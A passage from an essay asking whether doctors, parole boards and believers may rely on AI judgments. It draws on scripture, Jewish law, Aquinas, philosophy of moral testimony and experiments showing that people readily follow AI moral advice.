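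A defender of human judgment could point out that societies already accept some preventable harm to uphold a principle. The right to silence and the demand for proof beyond reasonable doubt let some guilty people go free, and some of them hurt someone again. Few people would abolish these protections even if they were shown the number of victims. Critics can reply that these rules also protect the victims, who might one day be accused themselves. It is less clear that a human parole judge offers ordinary people comparable protection.

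The board might also be able to involve a person without making the forecast less accurate. A member could meet the prisoner, listen to him, explain the decision and take responsibility for it, while the AI supplied a forecast that nobody was free to change. This would satisfy a duty to pay attention to the prisoner, but not a duty to decide.

Finally, the objector can question what the researchers counted. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that accuracy may not be the only or the most important aim of a court. A comparison that scores only reoffending will count some of a judge's reasons, such as what a thief deserves, as mistakes. Better data will remove some of these gaps, but neither it nor surveys in which people rate an AI's moral advice can produce a count of correct decisions about mercy. If a board member votes to release the dying prisoner and he steals a car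 in his last month, the statistics will count his release as an error, but she might reasonably say that she would vote the same way again.

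## Can a believer answer before God for a decision made by AI?

A board member who votes to release a dying man can defend her vote to her colleagues. If she is a Jew, a Christian or a Muslim, she may also expect to defend it to God. How she could do so is less obvious if she simply followed a machine.

In Ezekiel 18, the prophet tells Judeans exiled in Babylon to stop repeating a proverb that the fathers ate sour grapes and the children's teeth were set on edge. He says a robber dies for his own sins even if his father was righteous, and a good man does not die for his father's sins. Paul reminds Christians in Rome who looked down on one another over food and holy days that each person will give God an account of himself (Romans 14:12). According to the Qur'an, no soul bears another's burden (6:164), and people should not follow what they have no knowledge of, as they will answer for their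 hearing, sight and heart (17:36).

Qur'an 33:67-68 is the passage closest to the case of AI. People in hellfire plead that they obeyed their leaders, who led them astray, and they ask God to double those leaders' punishment. A doctor who told God that she had only followed an AI system's recommendation would be making much the same plea. In 7:38, when others make a similar request, God replies that the punishment is doubled for everyone.

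But God does not condemn these people for obedience itself. One verse earlier, in 33:66, they wish they had obeyed God and his messenger instead. Ezekiel and Paul likewise say who will answer for a life without requiring that person to do all the thinking in it. The verse about knowledge comes closest to requiring a person's own judgment, though early commentators applied it to such things as slander and false witness. Even if it covers AI, someone who has studied a system's record has some knowledge, because she knows that the system is reliable, though not why it is right about this patient. Muslim jurists have long argued over a similar question about *taqlid*, following a jurist without examining his proofs.

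### Three claims about responsibility

People who cite these texts against AI often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that a person remains responsible for a decision she gives to someone else. The second is that she must not let someone else do the judging. The third is that somebody must answer to the people the decision affects, by explaining it and making amends if it was wrong.

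Ezekiel and the Qur'an support the claim that a person cannot transfer responsibility to someone else, but it does not follow that he must make every judgment himself. Suppose a father cannot tell whether his daughter needs an operation. He asks around, finds a surgeon with an excellent record and does what she recommends. He is fully responsible for choosing her, and would be badly at fault if he had picked a drunk. Nobody thinks he should have made the diagnosis himself. If anything, the claim makes delegation less troubling, because it means nobody can escape responsibility by delegating.

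The father still does some of the judging, since he has to judge the surgeon. An objector might conclude from this that nobody can hand over judgment completely. That is true, but it rules out very little delegation, because a parole board that chose a system carefully and then let it run for ten years would also have judged in this sense.

Some duties cannot be delegated. Jewish law generally lets people act through agents, and the rabbis found support for this in the Passover lamb, which one man slaughters on behalf of his household. The medieval commentary Tosafot Rid asks why someone can't, then, tell a friend to sit in the sukkah, the festival hut, for him. Its answer, as given in a lecture outline by the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, is that people must perform some commandments with their own bodies.

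An objector therefore has to show that judging is more like sitting in the sukkah than like slaughtering the lamb. This is hard to show for diagnosis, whose purpose is to help the patient get well. It is easier for forgiveness, because a woman can hardly have a machine forgive her brother for her. Parole decisions fall in between because they are only partly forecasts.

### Sending someone to do wrong

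Jewish law usually treats an agent's act as the act of the person who sent him, but it makes an exception for wrongdoing. If Reuben asks Simon to commit a sin and Simon does it, Simon alone is liable. In Hadran's *Kiddushin 42*, an online edition of the Talmud's discussion, the rabbis reason that when a master's words conflict with his student's, one should obey the master. Here the master is God and the student is Reuben, so Simon should have refused. The sender is still liable in some cases, such as when he tells his agent to misuse property that someone left in his care.

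If the rule that there is no agency for sin applied to AI, a hospital could blame its software. But elsewhere in the Talmud, the rabbis limit the rule in a way that seems to exclude that defense. Hadran's *Bava Metzia 10* describes their discussion of a thief who is liable for an animal found in his courtyard. If the courtyard acquired the animal as his agent, the case seems to contradict the rule. Ravina answers that the rule applies only when the agent can be held liable, which a courtyard cannot be. Rav Samma answers that it applies only when the agent can choose whether to act. Under either answer, the rule does not cover a courtyard, so its owner is liable.

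Rabbi Daniel Nevins used this discussion in a legal opinion on AI, which Conservative Judaism's law committee approved 18–0 in 2019. In a passage reprinted in Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025), he writes that whipping a self-driving car would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for "stealing" a goat. He also says machines cannot refuse orders within their operating limits. That description is out of date, since chatbots now decline some requests they could easily carry out.

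Ravina and Samma disagree about when a sender is liable for what his agent does. A priest may not marry a divorced woman, but an ordinary Israelite may. If a priest sends an Israelite to betroth a divorced woman to him, Ravina holds the priest liable because the ban does not apply to the Israelite. Samma does not, because the Israelite could have refused. A user could argue from Samma's view that an AI able to refuse takes the blame for what it agrees to do, but he would have to show that a trained refusal is a choice in Samma's sense, which is doubtful. The argument fails on Ravina's view because no court can hold software liable.

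Later authorities add another reason to blame the user. Yeshivat Har Etzion's lesson *A Shaliach for an Aveira* explains that some of them base the rule on the idea that a sender can't seriously expect his agent to obey him over God. Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century authority known as the Rema, therefore cites the view that the sender is liable if he picks a habitual sinner, who will probably do as he asks. According to another Yeshivat Har Etzion lesson, the Rema also lifts the rule when the agent does not know that the act is forbidden. Someone who picks a machine because it reliably does what he asks is in a similar position. Other authorities reject both exceptions because they regard the rule as a scriptural decree that does not depend on the sender's expectations, though they still have to account for the case of the courtyard.

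All these cases involve a sender who wants the forbidden thing done, whereas a hospital wants its patients to get well. In a closer parallel, a man sends fire with a child, or with someone else whom ancient law classed as incompetent, and the fire does damage. Human law exempts him, but he is liable "according to the laws of Heaven". If he sends it with a competent adult, only the adult is liable.

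A very accurate AI fits neither description. It carries the fire more safely than most adults, but it can no more answer for the damage than a child can. The man who used a child was wrong both to take a foolish risk and to leave his neighbour with nobody to sue. With better AI, the risk is no longer foolish, but the neighbour still has nobody to sue.

### Honest mistakes

The rabbis also considered people who trust a wrong ruling in good faith. In Sefaria's *Mishnah Horayot*, if a court mistakenly permits something the Torah forbids, a man who acts on the ruling owes no sin-offering, the sacrifice for an unwitting sin, because he relied on the court. A judge who knew that the court was wrong, or a student qualified to issue rulings, does owe one if he follows the ruling.

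If the court then reverses itself and the man doesn't hear about it, Rabbi Shimon exempts him. Rabbi Elazar thinks he owes a provisional offering if he was at home, where he could have heard the news, but not if he had gone overseas. When most of the people have followed the court's mistaken ruling, three rabbis all require an offering but disagree about who should bring it. Rabbi Meir has the judges bring a bull, and Rabbi Yehuda has each of the twelve tribes bring one. Rabbi Shimon requires thirteen bulls, one from each tribe and one from the court.

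These rules suggest how much excuse different users of AI might have. A doctor able to recognize an error has less excuse than her patient. A hospital that ignores a notice withdrawing the software is like the man at home who could have heard the news. But the rules do not give AI users the protection that the court's followers have. A court cannot issue a full ruling if even one member is unqualified, however wise he is, and the rabbis disqualified converts and men too old to father children. The protection therefore depends on the court's standing as well as its accuracy, and AI has no such standing. A person who follows AI is in the same position as anyone else who acts without a court's ruling. Jewish Virtual Library's *Tractate Horioth* translates the rule as "Whoever relies upon his own judgment is liable". He may still rely on the AI, but if it is wrong, he must bring the offering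 himself.

In *Summa Theologiae 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argues that it is always bad to act against conscience, even a mistaken one, because someone who does what she believes is wrong chooses it as something wrong. For example, a man who believes a proconsul's order comes from the emperor defies the emperor if he ignores it, whoever actually gave the order. By the same reasoning, a doctor who believes that God wants her to decide in person would do wrong by handing the decision to an AI.

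Aquinas thinks that following a mistaken conscience excuses a person only if the mistake concerns the circumstances and does not come from negligence. A man who thinks he ought to sleep with another man's wife has no excuse, because he should know God's law, but a man who honestly mistakes another woman for his own wife does. A doctor who follows an AI into a wrong diagnosis resembles the second man only if the doctor checked the AI's record first.

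The same test applies to a doctor who ignores the AI. If she thinks her own judgment is better only because she has refused to look at the figures, her ignorance is voluntary. She is then forbidden to act against her conscience and guilty if she follows it, but Aquinas answers that a person in this position is not trapped, because she can give up the mistake.

### Is it negligent to ignore a better judge?

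An outcome-based critic can use the believer's own premise against her. If she will answer to God for what happens to her patients, she should do whatever is most likely to keep them from harm. The more seriously she takes God's judgment, the more reason she has to follow a better opinion over her own. In Ezekiel 33, a watchman sees an army coming and does not blow the trumpet, and God holds him to account for the people who die. The critic might compare a doctor who ignores a better AI to a watchman who could see further from the tower but chooses to stay on the ground.

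In the earlier invented example, when the people and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 4,000 times and the people 2,000 times. If the AI disagrees with a doctor who has the same record as those people and no special information about the patient, she should think she is twice as likely as the AI to be wrong. If she follows her own opinion anyway, her sincerity is not enough to defend the decision.

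Nevins (2019) writes in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* that if autonomous systems came to act with greater moral consistency than people, their use might be "not only permissible but arguably mandatory". He credits this argument to a colleague, Yoni Brafman, and adds that it also applies outside war. But in *Artificial Intelligence*, his own summary of the opinion, he concludes that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death. The two statements conflict only if remaining responsible means making each decision oneself.

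The doctor could fairly reply that God will ask whether she did her duty, not how many patients survived. But she would then have to show that her duty includes deciding in person, and the texts about accountability do not show this. She has a stronger argument if she asks what exactly the AI does better. An AI may be better at forecasting how long a patient will live but no better at deciding how much pain an extra month is worth. The charge of negligence applies to that second judgment only under the strong form of the outperformance assumption.

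### What a doctor owes her patients

Suppose an oncologist must decide whether to recommend another gruelling course of chemotherapy for each of two patients, Thomas and Ruth. She is inclined to treat both, but the hospital's AI, which has a better record than she does, recommends treating neither, and she follows its advice. The AI is right about Thomas, whom the drugs would have killed within weeks, but wrong about Ruth, who would have lived another ten years with treatment. By the time a new scan reveals the mistake, it is too late to help Ruth.

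The philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a doctor owes care to particular patients because she is their doctor, just as a judge owes justice and respect to the defendants in her courtroom. If the doctor merely reports the AI's conclusion, she has not taken up that duty, even if the conclusion is correct.

Thomas's case shows that a duty of care cannot by itself require the oncologist to overrule a better judge. If she had insisted on her own judgment, she would have killed him, and it would be strange to call that better care. The duty can require her to find out what Thomas wants from the time he has left, check that the system had the right facts about him, and explain the recommendation herself.

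In Ruth's case, the duty matters most after the mistake. The oncologist has to tell her what happened, treat her pain and not send her to the software company with her questions. The oncologist owes Ruth this even if she was not careless. The sin-offering is a useful comparison because it was for people who had done wrong without meaning to, and they still had to bring it themselves.

Susienka also argues that AI decisions deny people *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply as moral agents. In her view, someone must bear the weight of a grave decision and take in what it means for the life of the person it affects. She thinks an AI cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.

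If Thomas received the verdict in an automated message, he would have good reason to feel that nobody had taken him seriously. But suppose the oncologist tells him her recommendation in person and stands by it. She seems to recognize him fully, even though the AI's output determined what she recommended. Susienka's view of this case is unclear. Susienka asks for a human to endorse the AI's judgment for this particular person, which the oncologist has done, but doubts that human sign-off is enough, because people under pressure rarely overrule a machine and come to feel less responsible for the result.

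The answer depends on what counts as endorsement. The oncologist can honestly say that she endorses the recommendation because the system is right more often than she is. If that reason is enough, recognition is compatible with delegation. But if she may endorse only what her own medical reasons support, recognition would have required her to give Thomas the drugs.

Ruth might complain that the AI treated her as one of a type. Susienka sympathizes, and claims that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". That claim is too strong, because a doctor's prognosis also rests on other patients, and most people with a lump would like to know that nine in ten such lumps are harmless. If the AI overlooked something unusual about Ruth, her complaint is about its accuracy. Recognition ensures that she hears the news from someone who understands what she has lost, which is worth having,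 though she would surely give it up for the ten years.

Susienka allows that other considerations can outweigh recognition, so AI may sometimes be the best option. She would let people choose an AI judge, for instance because human courts have treated them with prejudice. She wants people to have a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, with the public deliberating about which ones. Her position is more modest than Benanti's ban on letting machines take life or liberty. It is also easier to defend against a critic with figures showing that AI decides better, because it does not force Thomas to accept a worse decision.

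### When nobody was careless

Ruth may also want to know whom to blame, and there may be no one. The oncologist checked the system's record. The engineers tested the system thoroughly and could not have foreseen this error, and the hospital bought the safest product available. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the *responsibility gap* in 2004. He argued that it is unfair to hold the makers or operators of a learning machine responsible for behaviour they can neither predict nor control.

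Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". He argued that if an autonomous weapon massacres soldiers trying to surrender, none of the programmer, the commander or the machine can fairly take the blame. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who also act on their own without being fully responsible. Since he thought a war could be fought justly only if someone could answer for the deaths in it, he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

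Ruth's case has such a gap, but Thomas's does not, because nothing went wrong in his. More accurate AI would not close the gap. Relying on a poor system is careless, so whoever does so is at fault for the errors that result. As the system improves, it makes fewer errors, but relying on it becomes reasonable, so a larger share of the remaining errors are nobody's fault.

A believer should worry less about how the gap in responsibility affects her standing before God than about how it affects Ruth. God presumably knows who was careless, and if nobody was, there is no guilt to assign. The oncologist can truthfully tell God that she looked for the best judgment available and acted on it. Ruth, who has medical bills to pay, cannot know as God does whether anyone was careless.

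A legislature could help her by adopting a rule like the one about the courtyard, making whoever puts an AI to work liable for what it does. The hospital would then have to compensate Ruth and provide someone to answer her questions, which would achieve some of the traceable responsibility that Pope Leo's encyclical calls for. But such liability does not show that anyone did wrong, and a hospital may be tempted to pretend that it does. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned in a 2019 study for the Council of Europe that people who supervise machines can become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control. If the hospital names the oncologist as responsible and then disciplines her for the death, she could fairly quote the exiles' proverb about the sour grapes. The hospital should pay Ruth whether or not anyone was at fault, and discipline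 only people who skipped the checks.

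## Is it wrong to accept a moral conclusion on trust?

A father does nothing odd if he takes a surgeon's word that his daughter needs an operation. Suppose he then asks the surgeon whether it would be wrong to tell the girl that the operation won't hurt. The surgeon says it would, but gives no reason. The father can't see what is wrong with a kind lie to a frightened child, but he believes the surgeon because she seems like a good person. Many people feel that something is wrong with taking her word on the moral question, even if she is right about both the operation and the lie.

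*Moral testimony* is another person's statement that something is right or wrong, taken as a ground for believing it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls it pure when the speaker gives no reasons. A lorry driver who knows nothing about steel can take an engineer's word that a bridge will hold ten tons, but an adult who believes that lying is wrong only because an expert told him so seems to lack something. Pessimists about moral testimony think he does, while optimists think he may be doing what he should.

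The puzzle arises even if morality has right answers. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined a phone app that answers ethical questions the way a map app gives directions. He allowed that moral claims can be true and that some people know which ones are, but still thought there was something wrong with relying on the app.

Howell separates several things a person might want from an adviser. A woman who asks her priest whether she may eat meat might be relying only on his knowledge of how much animals suffer, which is a question of fact. If her parents ask her whether they were good parents, and she is torn between honouring them and telling the truth, she might ask the priest to weigh values she already holds. Or she might take a wholly new value from him. Howell finds the reliance on facts harmless, the help with weighing somewhat troubling, and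 the new value the most troubling. A parole board accepts moral testimony from an AI if it defers to the system on whether a man has served long enough, but not if it defers only on whether he will reoffend.

### What the father is missing

Hills answers that the father may know that the lie is wrong, but he lacks *moral understanding*, which she explains as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why the lie is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give it in his own words. He can draw the conclusion when given the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. He can also do both in similar cases, such as whether to tell the girl's brother that she is in no danger. People acquire such abilities by practice, so the father cannot get them just by taking the surgeon's word.

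Hills also thinks understanding affects the moral worth of people's actions. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does so because someone told him it was the right thing to do. She thinks his action lacks moral worth because, although he means well, he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it seems to do the right thing for a good reason, and Markovits sees no reason to treat moral advice differently.

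Even if Hills is right about moral worth, it is unclear whether the father should have ignored the surgeon. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that understanding is worth more than knowledge alone, but points out that this makes testimony less than ideal, not bad. If the father disregards what he heard, he has neither understanding nor knowledge. Hills accepts much of this. She compares people who lack full understanding to people who lack temperance. Some can practise by having one glass of wine, while others will fail and shouldn't try. Similarly, some people should practise judging, while others do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Her account therefore gives a religious objector an ideal to aim at, but not a prohibition on relying on testimony.

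Robert Hopkins, another pessimist, comes closer to prohibiting reliance on moral testimony. He thinks that such testimony can supply knowledge, but that a further rule forbids using that knowledge, because people must grasp the moral reasons for themselves. A juror who read in a newspaper that the defendant had confessed might be in a similar position. She may know that he is guilty, but she must not convict him on that basis. If Hopkins is right, a more accurate AI would provide more moral knowledge, and the rule would still forbid using it. But the rule about jurors protects defendants, whereas a rule against using moral testimony seems mainly to protect the character of the person judging, and may leave others worse off.

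Neither account counts against an AI that explains itself well. If the father asks a chatbot why the lie is wrong, and comes to see that his daughter will need to trust him about the next operation, he is no longer deferring. Knutzen goes further in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, arguing that what sustains a moral belief matters more than how it began. If someone told a woman that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, it would be disappointing if she still believed it twenty years later only because she had heard it. Nobody would mind if she still took the same person's word about the foxes' mating habits. Knutzen concludes that the presumption is against moral deference, but that urgency can override it. On this view, a board member could accept an AI's moral verdict when a decision about a dying man's release can't wait, as long as she thinks the question through afterwards.

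### Who is the expert?

Sarah McGrath raises a different problem, which is how to tell who the moral experts are. Anyone can check a weather forecast by looking out of the window, but the father can check the surgeon's moral opinions only against his own. Howell describes the resulting dilemma, in which the father can't establish that the surgeon gives right answers unless he can recognize them himself, but doesn't need her if he can.

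Howell thinks people can identify a good moral adviser even on questions they can't judge well themselves. A man who judges well about honesty between friends could find someone with an excellent record on that subject and then trust her about the treatment of animals. He could also accept other people's word that she is wise, as most people do with scientists. Hills adds that she needs to be right only about the question at hand. These replies suit human advisers better than AI, because people have long experience of how honesty in small matters goes with honesty in large ones in human beings, and much less experience of which traits go together in a machine.

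But the difficulty of finding experts cannot be the whole explanation. Howell imagines a man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe that abortion is wrong. The man has no special reason to distrust his former self, and he would accept his former self's word about his wife's name. It would still be strange for him simply to adopt the old belief about abortion.

McGrath, quoted in Sliwa (2012), *In defense of moral testimony*, also argues that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better placed than others to discover them. Deferring to those people should then seem no odder than deferring to someone about geography. The puzzle is more pressing for most religious believers because they think there are such facts.

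### The people who bear the mistakes

Sliwa thinks the pessimists have been misled by peculiar examples. In one, Sam sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive new suit, and phones a friend to ask what he should do. It is disturbing that Sam needs to ask, not that he believes the answer. Sliwa's own examples are more ordinary. An engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding, and they consult a friend because they suspect that self-interest is biasing their judgment. A journalist asks a friend whether evading her family's questions about a dangerous trip would be lying. Few people would find fault with either, and Sliwa argues that taking such advice is often the same thing as accepting moral testimony. She compares spotting unfairness to reading an X-ray, which people do better after they have seen many.

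The couple and the journalist already care about fairness and honesty and want help applying them, so a pessimist could accept these cases and still object to taking a new value on trust. Sliwa doubts that anyone can sharply distinguish getting help with applying a value from taking a new one on trust.

In *A defense of moral deference*, David Enoch (2014) argues that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes a duty. He focuses on the people who might be wronged rather than the person making the judgment. The main premise, as given in an abstract headed *Moral Deference*, is that people must minimize their risk of acting wrongly when other things are equal.

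Suppose a head teacher has to decide a hundred disciplinary cases. She would decide 70 of them justly on her own, and a retired colleague would decide 95 justly. If she relies on her own judgment, she wrongs 30 pupils, and if she follows his, she wrongs 5, so relying on herself exposes each pupil to six times the risk. On this argument, making the decisions herself doesn't justify the extra risk, just as making the school bus's brakes herself wouldn't justify driving with brakes six times as likely to fail.

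She might reply that she would listen to her colleague but follow her own view when they disagreed. In those cases, like the doctor who overrules a better AI, she is more likely to be wrong than he is. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 32 cases out of 100, and he will be right in 28.5 of those, or about 89%.

This is a serious problem for the pessimists, because the pupils suffer from mistakes made for the sake of the head teacher's own understanding. Enoch can also explain why deference seems fishy. A good person's feelings respond to the cruelty or unfairness of an act, not to the bare fact that it is wrong. The father who takes the surgeon's word knows that the lie is wrong but may feel nothing about it, which is a shortcoming even if he was right to believe her.

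The argument works only if the head teacher knows roughly how reliable her adviser is. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or only 40% of the time. Her best estimate of his reliability is then 67.5%, slightly below her own record, so the duty to minimize risk requires her to rely on herself. McGrath's difficulty doesn't refute Enoch, but it lowers the reliability that a sensible person would assign to an adviser, and might lower it a great deal for an unfamiliar machine.

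### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about machines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His principle of epistemic deference holds that a superintelligence would be more likely than people to have true beliefs on most topics, so people should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. Bostrom used the principle to argue that the builders of such a system should leave it much of the work of finding out what to value, rather than write their own moral theory into it.

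The principle covers morality only if intelligence helps in finding moral truths. Christians have some reason to doubt this, since in Matthew 11:25 Jesus thanks God for hiding things from the wise and revealing them to infants. If moral insight depends on humility or grace, a system could surpass everyone at physics and still be a poor guide to mercy. But this objection is about the system's performance, so it doesn't apply under the strong form of the outperformance assumption.

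Linda Zagzebski adapts an idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority to defend *preemption*, which means letting an authority's judgment replace your own reasons instead of weighing the two together. Lange (2025) sets out the usual argument for this view in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. If the authority reliably outperforms you, any mixture of its judgment with yours risks being less accurate than its judgment alone.

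In the head teacher's case this is nearly right. If she has only her verdict and her colleague's to weigh, she should side with him every time, so weighing and preemption give the same result. They differ only when she has unusual grounds for confidence. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 cases she knows something about the pupil that he doesn't, and that she is right 99% of the time in such cases while he is still right 95% of the time. If she trusts herself in those 10 and him in the other 90, she can expect 4.6 errors instead of 5. But if her confidence in those 10 is misplaced and she is right in only 80% of them, she can expect 6.5. So weighing helps her a little if she knows her own limits, but hurts her more if she doesn't. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse by weighing.

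Lange nevertheless defends weighing. He worries that users will assume a successful AI has considered everything they know, and that a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained output will be left with no reasons at all. He argues that users should defer to a proven system unless the question lies outside the field in which it has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

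Lange's rule is closer to preemption than Lange suggests, since a user who finds none of the four exceptions defers. But in moral matters the exceptions would nearly always apply. Nobody has validated a system on whether a prisoner has been punished enough, and comparably reliable authorities disagree about most hard moral questions. So under Lange's rule, a doctor could defer to AI about a scan but should not defer about whether a dying man should have more treatment. The rule needs no special principle about morality to reach this result, and she could defer about the treatment too if someone validated a system for such questions.

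### Trusting God about right and wrong

A religious objector who agrees with the pessimists that adults should not accept moral conclusions on another's word faces a problem, because Jews, Christians and Muslims accept some on God's word. Consider a Christian who believes that divorce is wrong because Jesus said so, but can't see why it would be wrong for her miserable sister. Like the father, she accepts a moral conclusion on trust. If relying on moral testimony is bad in itself, so is part of her faith, and she needs an objection that applies to AI but not to God.

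A religious objector could point out that God is never wrong. That is true if God is as she believes, but it makes the difference between trusting God and trusting an AI one of reliability. She has no need to ask an AI about questions on which she thinks God has spoken clearly. On other questions, the alternative to the AI's judgment is her own, and she doesn't claim to be infallible.

A believer could also say that God commands rather than testifies. A legislature that sets a speed limit creates the limit by doing so. Likewise, if God's will makes acts right or wrong, obeying him is different from believing an expert. This is a good reason to deny that an AI could make moral rules. But an AI adviser need only claim to report them, and believers already rely on reports. A believer who reads Exodus in English, for example, trusts copyists and translators about what God commanded.

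Scripture often appeals to understanding. Exodus 23:9 forbids the Israelites to oppress foreigners because they had been foreigners in Egypt, a reason they could grasp from experience. In Genesis 18, Abraham argues with God about destroying Sodom and asks, "Shall not the Judge of all the earth do right?" But in Genesis 22, God gives no reason when he tells Abraham to sacrifice his son, and Abraham sets out to do it. Kant thought Abraham should have replied that he was certain he must not kill his son, but not certain that the voice was God's. That is good advice for anyone whose AI recommends something monstrous, however good its record, because acting on a rare mistake would then do far more harm than ignoring the AI usually does.

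The believer's best reply is probably that her trust in God is part of a relationship. It doesn't depend on having checked his record, and she doesn't stand ready to withdraw it. Trusting a machine that way would be a kind of idolatry. This gives her a principled objection to letting an AI's judgment preempt her own on moral matters, one that doesn't weaken as the AI improves. But it doesn't rule out the conditional trust that Lange describes, which is the kind she already gives to surgeons.

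### What people do with moral advice from AI

The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarizes four preregistered studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, with 2,604 participants in total. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same moral advice. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than with a person.

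Distrust of AI moral advice may not make much difference to what people believe. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people in Britain six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after someone online offers $300. Participants marked their answers on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. Those who read advice in favour of the selfish option answered about 13 points closer to it than those who read the opposite advice. Participants rated a human philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, by 58 to 51 out of 100, but whether the advice was labelled as coming from the philosopher or ChatGPT had no detectable effect on how far it moved them.

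In a second study, 490 people first chatted with an AI that gave either useful or absurd advice, such as suggesting interpretive dance and potted plants to a participant who asked about lazy teammates. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful system at 38 and the absurd one at −33. Yet when the two systems then gave the same moral advice, the researchers found no difference in how much it swayed people. Answers moved by 18.5 points on average.

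The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. Selfish advice was no more persuasive with plausible reasons than when it merely restated the dilemma. Across those two groups, the average answer fell from 25 to 17 on the same scale. Absurd reasons, such as the risk that an underpriced laptop might feel unappreciated, moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough. That conclusion may be premature. The main reason to sell to the stranger is an extra hundred dollars, which participants knew about before they read any advice, so they might have ignored the stated reasons because they learned little from them.

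An experiment with higher stakes gave a similar result. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five others. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him.

| Source of advice | Argument given? | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push |
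|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the source made a statistically significant difference. The advice came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, which gave opposite recommendations when users worded the question differently. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas distressing and welcome any way out.

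Enoch defends deferring to an adviser because the adviser is more reliable, so his argument doesn't justify this kind of deference. These participants changed their judgments about as much when they had just rated the source as useless. People also shifted towards whichever recommendation they received about the stranger on the bridge, although the recommendations were opposites and can't both be right.

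People seem to care about reasons when they choose an adviser. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people three chatbots fitted to their values. The most popular, with 40% of choices, used the participant's own values to argue for the decision those values seemed to oppose. For new tasks, participants rejected all three chatbots in 12% of choices about consulting one and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that many people who would ask an AI about a moral question would not delegate the decision to it.

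### Being rated wise

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated ethical advice from the model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. The result shows that chatbots are good at giving advice that people rate highly, but Landes and colleagues cite it as a sign that chatbots are good at giving moral advice.

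Ratings depend on things other than wisdom. In the bridge experiment, people who followed the advice found the same words more plausible when they thought they came from ChatGPT than when they thought they came from a moral adviser. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the quality of generous advice at 79 out of 100 and of selfish advice at 39. Perhaps they were right to, but an adviser who always recommended generosity would have scored well even when generosity was foolish. Wise advice can also get low ratings because it is unwelcome. In Jeremiah 28, the prophet Hananiah promises that the exile in Babylon will be over within two years, and listeners would probably have rated him above Jeremiah, who has been predicting a longer exile.

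Jeremiah's test for a prophet who promises peace is to wait and see whether peace arrives. That works for forecasts, but it would not show that the prophet is a good moral guide. Deuteronomy 13 warns that a prophet whose sign comes true may still urge people to worship other gods, and tells them not to listen to him.

A measure of moral wisdom would need an answer key that doesn't just record what the raters already approve of. One could build it from cases that everyone affected had argued over for a long time, until most of them agreed. The raters should not know who or what gave each answer, and serious mistakes should count for more than trivial ones. The test would also have to include hard cases, because a perfect score on easy questions, such as whether Sam should save the child, shows only that the adviser is as good as an ordinary decent person. But there is no agreed key for the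 hard questions, where superior wisdom would matter.

Hills's list of abilities suggests a partial substitute. Examiners could reword a case, or change a detail that shouldn't matter, and see whether the verdict and the reasons stay the same. They could then change a detail that should matter and see whether the verdict changes. The ChatGPT of 2022 would have failed these tests. Passing them would prove less than failing, because a fanatic can be consistent. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Hills's list neglects the importance of first-hand experience in coming to understand morality. If so, a machine might pass every such test without understanding what it is to be betrayed, though its advice about betrayal could still be right.

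Any answer key will also reflect the convictions of whoever writes it. A panel of Catholic theologians and a panel of utilitarians would mark many answers about euthanasia differently, so the same system might score 95% with one and 60% with the other. The head teacher knew that her colleague was right in 95 cases out of 100 only because that was a premise of the example. A company that makes the same claim about its moral adviser has to say who marked the answers, and a believer who rejects the markers' view of euthanasia has no reason to accept the score.

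## Do the virtues of seeking counsel favour a wiser AI?

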